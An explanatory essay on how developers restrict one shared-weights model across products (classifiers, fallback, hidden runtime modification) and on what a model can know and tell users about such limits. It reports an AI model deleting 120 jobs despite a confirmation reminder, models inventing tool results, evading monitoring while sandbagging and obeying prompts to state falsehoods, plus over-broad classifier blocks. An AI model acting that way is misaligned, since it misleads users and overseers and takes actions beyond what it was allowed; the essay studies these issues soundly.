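# Should a restricted AI model know what it is blocked from doing, and tell its users?

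## One model released with different restrictions

Some AI companies release a single trained language model in several versions. The public version has limits on what it will help with, mainly in fields such as hacking and biology, where the same answer can be useful to a defender or an attacker. Vetted customers get a version without some of those limits.

This arrangement raises the questions of whether the public version should know what its developer has blocked and whether users should learn about the blocks. The answers depend partly on whether the developer puts the blocks inside the model, in the text it reads, or in separate software around it.

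### Weights, training and the system prompt

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it predicts the next piece from the text so far. Training sets these numbers. The developer first runs an enormous collection of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. A later stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as the company wants. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, and a conversation changes only the text that the model reads.

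Some of that text comes from the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building a product on the model, places before the user's first message. The model receives these instructions every time, but the user usually does not see them.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company did not release it to the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

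On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic (2026) describes them as "two configurations" of one model with the same weights. Both cost developers the same and accept the same amount of text. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the difference is that Fable 5 includes a set of safety classifiers and Mythos 5 does not.

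The two products therefore have a shared base model, which is one set of trained weights that a company serves to different customers under different restrictions. A restriction is anything a developer adds to stop or weaken a model's help with some kinds of request. When no restriction takes effect, customers of both products get the same help. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch to another model, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

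Restrictions can also be removed for one subject and kept for another. For selected biology researchers, Anthropic planned a version with the biology and chemistry restrictions removed and the cybersecurity ones still in place. The labels "restricted" and "unrestricted" are therefore too crude, and even Mythos has limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests, the later Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

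The same arrangement holds for the current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) also finds that the models differ only in Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

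### Where a restriction can sit

The oldest kind of restriction is trained into the model's weights. In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests during post-training and rewards answers that decline them, until the model is likely to decline requests of that kind. A refusal, in the strict sense, is the model itself declining a request in its own words. Simple refusal training cannot give two products with the same base model different restrictions, since both inherit whatever the weights contain. A developer can get around this by training the model so that the range of requests it refuses can be adjusted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, describes this approach. For users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, the company can make the model refuse more conservatively and across a broader range of requests with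 both harmless and harmful uses.

A developer can restrict a model without changing its weights by writing in the system prompt, in ordinary language, what the model should decline or handle with care. The model takes these instructions into account along with everything else it reads. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat application, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. A business can give one group of customers a stricter prompt than another at almost no cost, but the restrictions work only to the extent that the model follows the prompt.

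A classifier does not rely on the model's cooperation. It is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those of a restricted kind. The cybersecurity safeguard on Fable 5.1 works in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A second language model, trained for this job, examines what the probe has passed on. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

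To train this safeguard, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges and reworked them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its restrictions should prevent.) Automated attackers then supplied more examples, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model takes many steps.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff write rules about allowed and restricted content, produce training examples that fit the rules, train the classifier on them, and check the result. The company also leaves a safety margin, so the classifier fires on some requests that are very probably harmless. A harmless request that a restriction catches is a false positive, and Fable 5 began with a great many because Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules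 and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

When a classifier fires, the simplest outcome is a block. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, software that calls the model directly then receives a response that usually gives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation, though some responses have no category. Anthropic labels this outcome a "refusal", which can be confusing because the model may not have written anything. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes more carefully between a classifier block and the model's own decision to decline, although developers see the same status label for both.

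The other consequence is fallback, which means handing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile applications this happens automatically, and the application tells the user which model took over. Software developers who use the model directly get a block by default and can choose fallback instead. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The classifier flags the request to Fable.
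2. The system sends the same request to a substitute model.
3. The substitute answers, and the response includes its name and a marker at the point of the handoff.

If part of Fable's answer is already on screen, the substitute continues from there. For about an hour afterwards, the system may send further requests in that conversation straight to the substitute. Those answers carry the substitute's name but no handoff marker, because Fable never received the requests, so a developer who checks only for the marker would miss them.

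When Fable 5 launched, the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's next most capable model. By August, biology requests went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* now lists both as permitted substitutes for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Opus model with its own classifiers. The drop in ability can be large. In Anthropic's test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working attack in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable 5.1 has identical weights, but its classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so the product performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore published no cybersecurity scores for it.

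Runtime modification keeps the original model in place but changes how it behaves on a flagged request while it still answers. Anthropic's first plan for Fable 5 included this kind of restriction for work on building frontier AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter article from launch day, quotes the original system card, which named three possible methods:

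- **Prompt modification** adds or rewrites text before it reaches the model. A system could, for instance, insert an instruction to keep the answer general.
- **A steering vector** is a direction added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour one way. While a model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a pattern in those numbers that goes with some trait, such as caution, and add that pattern during the calculation. No word of the prompt changes.
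- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of weights while leaving the bulk of the model alone. A developer can store this small set separately and switch it on for some requests only.

Anthropic did not intend users to see these changes when they happened. By June 11 it had replaced them with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Data filtering removes documents on a subject before training, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose, or at least stop producing, something it has learned. Both methods act on the weights, so they work poorly when several products share the same base model. If Anthropic had removed advanced virology from the weights behind Fable 5, the vetted biologists using Mythos 5 would have lost access to it too. A company that wants to sell the knowledge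 to some customers and withhold it from others must either keep more than one set of weights or put the restriction outside the weights.

| Restriction | Where it sits | What the model could notice | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights | Its own refusal, as part of the conversation | A refusal in the model's words |
| System-prompt instruction | Text ahead of the conversation | The whole instruction | The behaviour, but usually not the instruction |
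| Classifier block | Separate software | Usually nothing at the time | A missing answer, with a reason if the product shows one |
| Fallback | Separate software | Nothing at the time; later, perhaps, an answer it did not write | The substitute's name if the product shows it; otherwise perhaps a weaker answer |
| Altered prompt | Text that reaches the model | The added words, though perhaps not who added them | An ordinary-looking answer, perhaps a worse one |
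| Steering vector or add-on weights | The model's internal calculation | No text to read; at most a change in its own processing | An ordinary-looking answer, perhaps a worse one |
| Filtering or unlearning | Weights | A gap, much like any other gap in its knowledge | Ignorance or mistakes |

Answers that developers have weakened in this way can look like sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability while appearing to try. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for a model that strategically underperforms in evaluations, and found that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A model under a steering vector may give the best answer it can in its altered state, in which case the shortfall is the developer's choice. But a model that follows a system prompt telling it to write a poor answer and pass it off as a good one is sandbagging,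 because it takes part in the pretence. A user who sees only the answer has little chance of telling these cases apart.

### Should the model know, and should the user be told?

Whether a model knows about a restriction and whether the user is told about it are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible. Fallback shows that the user can be told even if the model doesn't know, because the application can deliver the notice by itself. Here "know" means only that the model has the information and can use it in its answers, whether or not it is conscious of anything.

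*The model knows and tells the user.* A pharmacy's chatbot has a system prompt that forbids advice on doses and instructs the model to say so. When a customer asks about a dose, the model says it cannot advise on doses in this service and suggests speaking to a pharmacist.

*The model does not know, but the user is told.* A Fable 5 user asks for help with an attack on a computer network. The classifier flags the request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the application shows the user that the model changed. This works even if Fable 5 has no information about the classifier.

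*The model knows, but the user is not told.* A business instructs the model in the system prompt to give only general answers about a competitor's product and to keep the instruction confidential. The user gets a vague answer and may assume the model can't do better. The secrecy depends on whether the model complies, which varies. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it obeyed system prompts instructing it to state falsehoods more often than its recent predecessors did.

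*Neither the model nor the user knows.* A steering vector weakens an answer about training a large AI model, but the prompt doesn't mention it and the user sees no notice. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 allowed for this. A user who had read the system card would have known that such limits existed, but not whether one had affected a particular answer.

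## Restrictions that users were not told about

A hidden restriction acts on a request without any sign to the user. The public may still know the restriction exists, because a company can publish a statement about that kind of restriction (a general disclosure) without ever telling users when it has acted on a particular request (a case-by-case notice). OpenAI and Anthropic both ran restrictions like this between September 2025 and June 2026, and both met strong objections once people noticed.

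### ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025

ChatGPT began choosing models for its users in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router, software that picks a model to answer each message. The router sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. Users could see little of this. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had failed for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber." In the same note, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

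On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a second use for the router. OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said it was doing this because its reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. This differs from fallback, because the substitute is more cautious and need not be weaker. The company did not promise to tell users when a switch happened.

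OpenAI had reason to be concerned, because a spring 2025 update to GPT-4o had made the model so flattering that it sometimes endorsed users' destructive feelings, including suicidal ones. OpenAI withdrew the update. When GPT-5 then replaced GPT-4o, which had a devoted following, many people complained that the new model was cold.

Users discovered the switches on September 27, when someone published technical data from ChatGPT conversations on the social network X. The data included the name of the model behind each answer and showed that some messages had gone to "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. A day later, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a pseudonymous user (Lex, 2025), examined 48 exchanges and identified those that the safety model had answered.

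Several of the messages were harmless. In one, the user only expressed pleasure at a reply. In another, the user asked how the view of "Nexus", a persona they had given the chatbot, differed from that of the underlying language model. Lex also compared two requests for a summary. A simple request to summarise the last reply stayed with GPT-5, while one that began with "That's amazing, Nexus" went to the safety model.

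This is weak evidence about the router's exact rule, because the exchanges came from one user's tests, the two summary requests differed in both praise and persona, and Lex relied on another language model to parse the data. But it does show that the router rerouted messages with no distress in them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that other users had got similar results and had found a second undocumented model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to receive prompts that might be requests for something illegal.

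Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on September 28 by confirming that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system routed each message separately, and each switch to another model was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

Lex's title calls the router "previously undisclosed", which is only partly right. OpenAI had made a general disclosure on September 2, but it described a narrower trigger than the one Turley confirmed. Telling users about a switch only when they asked was also a poor substitute for notifying them each time. Users had to suspect a switch before they would ask, and since the router judged each message separately, they would have had to keep asking. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth and received a stiff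 reply could easily have blamed the model or their own wording.

Paying subscribers also objected to losing their choice of model. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the routing off and that ChatGPT did not clearly show when it happened. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others found the system patronising and complained that it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting adults. These users wanted to make the choice themselves, so better notices would not have resolved their complaints.

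OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 3 update to the default model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards for such conversations.

In December the company removed part of the router. In a release note dated December 11, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, it ended automatic switching "for reasoning" for people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, who would now get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder suggested that the likely cause was that reasoning models can take minutes and most people do not want to wait. The note does not show that safety routing ended, because it concerned the function that sends hard questions to slower models, which Turley had described as similar to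 safety routing but separate from it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI restricted the help with hacking that users could get from GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for its programming tool, Codex. When OpenAI's systems flagged a request as cybersecurity work, they rerouted it to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model.

The rerouting began before all versions of Codex could display a message about it. OpenAI first added the message to a test version of the command-line program and said the other versions would follow within days. In the meantime, a fault made the system flag too much, so the older model also answered people whose work should not have triggered the restriction. Without a message, these programmers could only notice that the supposedly new model seemed disappointing.

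### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic published two accounts of Fable 5's restrictions on June 9, 2026, and they did not match. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn" and then described three classifiers. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If any of them fired, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and Anthropic promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

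A fourth restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card, in Section 1.5 on page 13. It applied to "frontier LLM development", the building of the most advanced large language models. Anthropic gave these examples:

- pretraining pipelines, the systems that prepare and feed in text during a model's first and largest stage of training
- distributed training infrastructure, which spreads that training across many machines
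- the design of chips that speed up machine learning

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording of the section, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Under that wording, Fable 5 would not hand requests about frontier model development over to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but runtime modification would make it less effective. The hidden limits applied only to these requests, so the restriction on distillation was visible.

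The original text gave reasons for the restriction, but they do not explain why users should not know about it. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, though it said it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and a technical barrier would also stop the developers most willing to break those terms.

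#### How many people it affected

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures suggest that the limits could affect a few customers heavily. If those organisations used Fable as much as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would have been altered (0.03 divided by 0.1). Organisations that build AI models probably use it far more than average, which would lower that share, but an affected organisation had no way to work out its own.

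The hidden version did go into service, since Anthropic's revised card refers to the version it launched. The card also says that earlier prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. By Anthropic's measurements, the launched version produced no more apparent distress than the unmodified model. Anthropic also interviewed the model about the safeguards while developing them.

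#### The objections

Critics responded within hours, some attacking the secrecy and others the restriction itself. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, argued against the secrecy. Lambert found the cybersecurity and biology classifiers frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them, because they notified users. But Lambert called a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" misaligned. Someone who builds models for a living could no longer trust Fable's help with that work.

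Lambert also pointed out that Anthropic already had a visible method for restricting three subjects but had hidden the restriction on the fourth, AI research, where it had a clear commercial interest in holding competitors back. Lambert asked why there was no classifier to hand AI research requests to a weaker model. Anthropic adopted almost exactly that arrangement within two days.

Willison raised a similar objection. He believed Anthropic had never before announced a silent intervention of this kind, and he disliked the idea of a model that would corrupt its answers on chip design to slow research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals.

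Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was concerned about the reputation of AI safety work. He thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies invoke safety to justify monopolistic behaviour (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Goldman also reported that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

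Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, was more troubled that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while holding everyone else back, so that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows science. Neyshabur imagined a Fable that became "a bit dumber" whenever research on Alzheimer's disease involved AI. Anthropic's stated target was much narrower, but medical researchers could not check whether the restriction stayed within it, because a false positive would have looked like an ordinary answer.

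Others feared that hidden limits would keep academics from testing the model properly, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic could point to a likely cause of the gap, since 20.9% of Fable's attempts had set off a safeguard and finished on Opus 4.8. Outside testers can also count such handoffs when they are visible, but if the model answers under a hidden modification, they see a lower score and have to guess why.

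Visible restrictions also make mistakes easier to catch. On June 10 the writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. The notice made this absurd false positive obvious, and by the next day the same question got a normal answer. If a hidden restriction had been wrongly triggered by a question about training methods, nobody could have reported it with the same confidence.

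#### The reversal

Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10. It told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Requests flagged as frontier model development would now go to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and users would see whenever this happened. Developers who called the model directly would receive a reason for the block, although Anthropic needed a few more days to add that reason to automatic fallback.

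The company also explained the secrecy for the first time. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. It warned that the new arrangement, which would notify users, might interrupt more harmless requests while the company refined its classifiers.

On June 11 Anthropic revised the system card and listed the changes at the front. The new Section 1.5 describes visible fallback and omits the 0.03% estimate. Anthropic had first reassured users that the limits would not affect "the vast majority of coding work", but now wrote that the classifiers should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research", which more directly addressed the people who had complained.

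The company also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier safeguards, which was part of a passage on the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. The hidden limits would have looked much like such undermining to a developer affected by them.

The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about access. Lambert credited Anthropic with changing the policy quickly but did not think this had restored trust. Willison wanted the company to drop this kind of restriction entirely. Howard's objection applied equally to the new policy, because outsiders working on frontier models still got Opus 4.8 while Anthropic kept the stronger model for itself.

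Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues from this episode that AI companies should take guarantees about the running system as seriously as the documents they publish on how they train their models to behave. A system that modifies a model while it is answering can override the trained behaviour, so those documents alone do not tell users how the model will behave.

### What was hidden, from whom and for how long

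| Case | What users could not see | Who was affected | How long it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT safety routing | That a stricter model had answered, unless they asked | People whose messages the router judged sensitive, including subscribers who had chosen another model | Users found it on September 27, 2025; OpenAI confirmed it the next day but offered the model's name only on request |
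| GPT-5.3-Codex | That the older GPT-5.2 had answered | Programmers whose work OpenAI's systems flagged, some of them by mistake | Until the message reached their version of Codex |
| Claude Fable 5 | That Anthropic had weakened the answer | By Anthropic's estimate, mostly fewer than 0.1% of organisations | From June 9, 2026 until the change that Anthropic announced late on June 10 and began rolling out that week |

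The Fable restriction had the smallest stated reach and was in place very briefly, but it provoked at least as much anger as the others. One reason is that far more people had reason to worry about it than were affected by it. Anyone working on language models who got a poor answer could suspect that the restriction was the cause, however small its estimated reach.

The ChatGPT switch was also easier for outsiders to detect than Fable's hidden limits. ChatGPT's technical data named the model that had answered, so users could notice the switch. Fable's limits left no such label because the same model answered under the same name. The public learned of them from a paragraph that Anthropic chose to publish, and without it they could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

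## What a model can know about its restrictions, and whether to tell it

After users discovered ChatGPT's safety routing, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would tell them which model was active if they asked. The accuracy of that answer depends on the information available to ChatGPT. A language model generates text from its weights and the text in its context, and a restriction that runs in separate software may not be reflected in either. The model may then have less information about its own limits than a customer who has read the company's announcements.

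### Five kinds of knowledge

A model can know one thing about its restrictions without knowing the others. It might know:

- the rule, meaning what its developer does and does not allow
- how it will itself respond to a given request
- that a filter outside it exists and may act on the conversation
- that something is modifying it at this moment
- which version of the model the customer is using

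A model that knows a rule may still break it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes a test session in which the model received a reminder that deleting data required fresh confirmation from the user. The model quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough, and deleted 120 jobs.

A model that knew the rules perfectly would still fail to predict some classifier decisions, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that the rules permit.

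Information about restrictions can reach a model through its training text, the system prompt, a notice in the conversation or introspection. A notice is text that the system inserts when something happens, such as a message that a classifier has flagged the last request. In introspection, a model reports facts about itself by accessing its own states rather than guessing from general knowledge.

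| What the model might know | Training text | System prompt | Notice in the conversation | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Yes, if it applies to every version | Yes | Yes, once a request has triggered it | Perhaps, for rules learned in training |
| How it will respond | Partly, from accounts of similar models | Partly | Only how it responded before | Perhaps |
| That an outside filter exists | Only if someone described it before training ended | Yes | Yes | No |
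| That something is modifying it now | No | Only if the system adds this for that request | Yes | Perhaps |
| Which version it is | No, if the versions share weights | Yes | Yes | No, if the versions share weights |

A model cannot detect an outside filter by introspection, because the filter changes nothing inside the model. The same is true of a probe, which only reads the model's internal activity. A steering vector changes that activity, so a model might notice it, though this has to be tested by experiment.

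### The shared-weights problem

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so any training affects both. If Anthropic trained the model to say that a classifier blocks its work on software attacks, this would be true for Fable's users but false for vetted defenders using Mythos. Training it to say the opposite would make the statement false for Fable's users instead.

A little arithmetic shows how firm this limit is. Suppose a user asks the model which version it is, nothing in the conversation gives a clue, and the model always answers either "Fable" or "Mythos". Let *p* be the probability that it answers "Fable". The same weights reading the same text give the same probabilities, so *p* is the same for both products. Fable is then right with probability *p*, and Mythos with probability 1 − *p*. If a share *f* of the questions comes from Fable users, the overall rate of correct answers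 is

*fp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*).

If Fable and Mythos have equal numbers of users, *f* is one half and the model will be right 50% of the time, however it was trained. If 99% of users are on Fable, a model that always answered "Fable" would be right 99% of the time but wrong for every Mythos user.

Anthropic used the same logic in its launch post, where it reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. One test of self-description supports this. Anthropic gave both versions human personas with firm instructions to stay in character, then had users probe indirectly, for example by asking to meet in person. Fable 5 acknowledged being an AI in 59% of cases and Mythos 5 in 58%. The test didn't cover whether the models would identify their version, but it shows that two products with the same weights can closely match in what they tell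 users about themselves.

Training can still teach a conditional fact that holds for both products, such as "if the system prompt says you are Fable, a classifier screens requests about cybersecurity". The model then needs the context to show which product it is running as. A developer who calls the model directly may send no system prompt, so the model lacks this information unless the company adds it. A product name may also not be enough, because the version planned for biology researchers has only some of Fable's limits. The context would need to list those limits by subject.

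### Safeguards that change after training

Companies often design or revise safeguards after a model's training, so the model cannot learn about those decisions during training. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5's hidden limits within two days of launch and rewrote its biology rules two months later.

Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. For Opus 5 this is May 2026. Anthropic says Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, with one exception, but it only launched Fable 5 in June, after that cutoff. Opus 5 therefore cannot have learned about its own safeguards from its training text, unless Anthropic added the facts at a later stage of training.

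Outdated knowledge of its restrictions can be worse for a model than no knowledge. Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026, the month Fable 5 launched and the dispute over its hidden limits took place. Its training text may therefore include accounts, accurate at the time, that Fable blocks almost all biology questions and will not look for flaws in source code, and that Anthropic secretly weakens some answers about AI development. All three claims were wrong by September 1, when Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 system card. The company had narrowed the biology block in August, and the card reports that users at every level of access can have Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code. A user who asked Fable 5.1 about its limits could get a confident but outdated answer.

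### What the substitute knows

When Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, users and developers get a notice, but the text given to Opus 4.8 may not include it. Without a note, the earlier answers look like Opus 4.8's own, and nothing in the text indicates that it is a substitute, that a classifier flagged the request, or what the classifier was looking for. Anthropic finished training Opus 4.8 before Fable 5 came out, so that training could not have covered this arrangement.

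This matters most when a user notices a drop in quality and asks, "Why can't you do this any more?" The substitute model that answers never had the ability, and it may deny that anything changed or make up a reason.

The substitute's ignorance may also affect safety. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic ran about 1,000 simulated investigations of each model with the safeguards on. When Opus 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, the combined system did slightly worse on several measures, including willingness to help with forbidden hacking, because Opus 4.8 was less well aligned than Opus 5. Anthropic still judged the combined system safer, since Opus 4.8 can do less damage when it helps.

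Telling the substitute model that a classifier had flagged the request might make it more careful, but might also make it suspicious of the harmless questions that the classifier flags. A neutral note with the subject and a warning that such flags are often mistaken would avoid some of this risk.

### "I cannot", "I will not" and "I am blocked"

A model that does not help can give three reasons. "I cannot" means it lacks the knowledge, skill or tool. "I will not" means it could help but declines. "I am blocked" means something outside the model would stop the answer, whatever the model would do.

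If a user asks Fable 5.1 for a software attack, "I cannot" would be a false answer, because Mythos 5.1 has the same weights and produces working attacks. "I will not" could also be false, since the model might be willing to help a legitimate defender. "I am blocked" would be accurate, but the model can only say so if someone has told it about the block. The user might respond to the first answer by looking for a more capable tool, to the second by explaining the purpose of the request, and to the third by applying for vetted access.

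Some evidence suggests that the first two reasons overlap inside a model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals from ignorance with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or unknowable, and another asked for something real but sensitive. The two could share a template, such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" The other two prompts were slightly edited versions of these that were fine to answer.

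The researchers ran the prompts through three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and through a version of each that they had trained further to refuse both from ignorance and for safety. At each layer, they subtracted the internal activity for the answerable twin from the activity for the refused prompt, then averaged the differences to get one direction for each kind of refusal. They compared the two directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer of closest agreement, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, so the two kinds of refusal share much of their internal mechanism.

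A simple detector trained to recognise safety refusals also distinguished refusals from ignorance from closely matched questions the model could answer, with 80–86% accuracy, but a detector trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to each kind of refusal appeared mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model determines that it will refuse before it determines why.

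If larger models work the same way, a model could settle on refusing before it has clearly represented why, and so could give the wrong reason. The study does not test this directly. It also kept only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, which removes the borderline cases where confusion seems most likely. The study does not cover blocks imposed by separate software. A classifier that runs outside the model leaves no signal in the model's layers, so a model given no text about the block has to guess.

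### How often models get their own situation wrong

No published test measures how often Fable misdescribes its classifiers. The nearest evidence comes from two tests in the Fable 5 card for what Anthropic calls situational hallucinations, which are a model's false statements or assumptions about its own circumstances.

The first test used 500 prompts that asked the model to run code, read a file or query a database without the tool to do so. The honest response was to say that the tool was missing. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. The second used 500 prompts that referred to something absent, such as a missing attachment or an earlier conversation that never took place. Mythos 5 scored 82%, Opus 4.8 scored 91% and Mythos Preview scored 94%.

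Mythos 5 therefore invented something in about 65 cases in the first test and 90 in the second. These figures don't show how often it does so in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the tool test from prompts that had already fooled an older model, Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, yet it did worse on the second test than three of its predecessors. Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which helps it on factual questions but hurts it when necessary information is missing. A model asked about a restriction it can't see is also missing necessary information.

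Two further examples show different failures. In one, a placeholder had replaced an image, but Mythos 5 described the image in detail anyway. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions, and these repeatedly mentioned fabrication. In the other, the model was supposed to search a collection of documents exhaustively but stopped after one step. The descriptions suggested that it was treating its text allowance as nearly used up, although a counter it could see showed 2.43 million tokens (pieces of text) remaining. The tool can produce false descriptions, so neither reading is certain, but the second case suggests that a model may ignore correct information about its situation.

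One newer model seems to do better on a related measure. The honesty sections of the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards do not include the two tests, but both cards report how often models misrepresent files, tool results or earlier messages in simulated sessions. Opus 5 scored about the same as its predecessors. Mythos 5.1 invented such inputs significantly less often than earlier models and was less likely to claim that it had finished a task when it had not.

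### The case for telling the model

A model that knows about a restriction has less need to invent a reason for it. When a user asks why an answer stopped halfway, a model with a notice in its context can repeat the notice. Without that information, it could give the right reason only by luck. The counter example shows that informing the model will not always work, and the tests above involve tools and attachments, so applying them to classifiers takes some extrapolation.

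A model that knows its restrictions could also give better advice, particularly before it runs into one. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, but its safeguards block the same work on compiled programs, the harder-to-read form in which software runs. Suppose a security engineer asks it to plan a review of a product that includes both. If the model knows about the limit, it can plan the source code review and suggest another way to handle the compiled programs. Otherwise, it may write a plan that its safeguards will block partway through.

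The application can tell the user about a block after it happens, as it does with fallback, but that notice can't help the model plan around one. A stronger objection to telling the model about its restrictions is that it may predict the classifier badly and discourage users from work that would have gone through. The model should therefore describe a block as possible, unless it has already seen one in the conversation.

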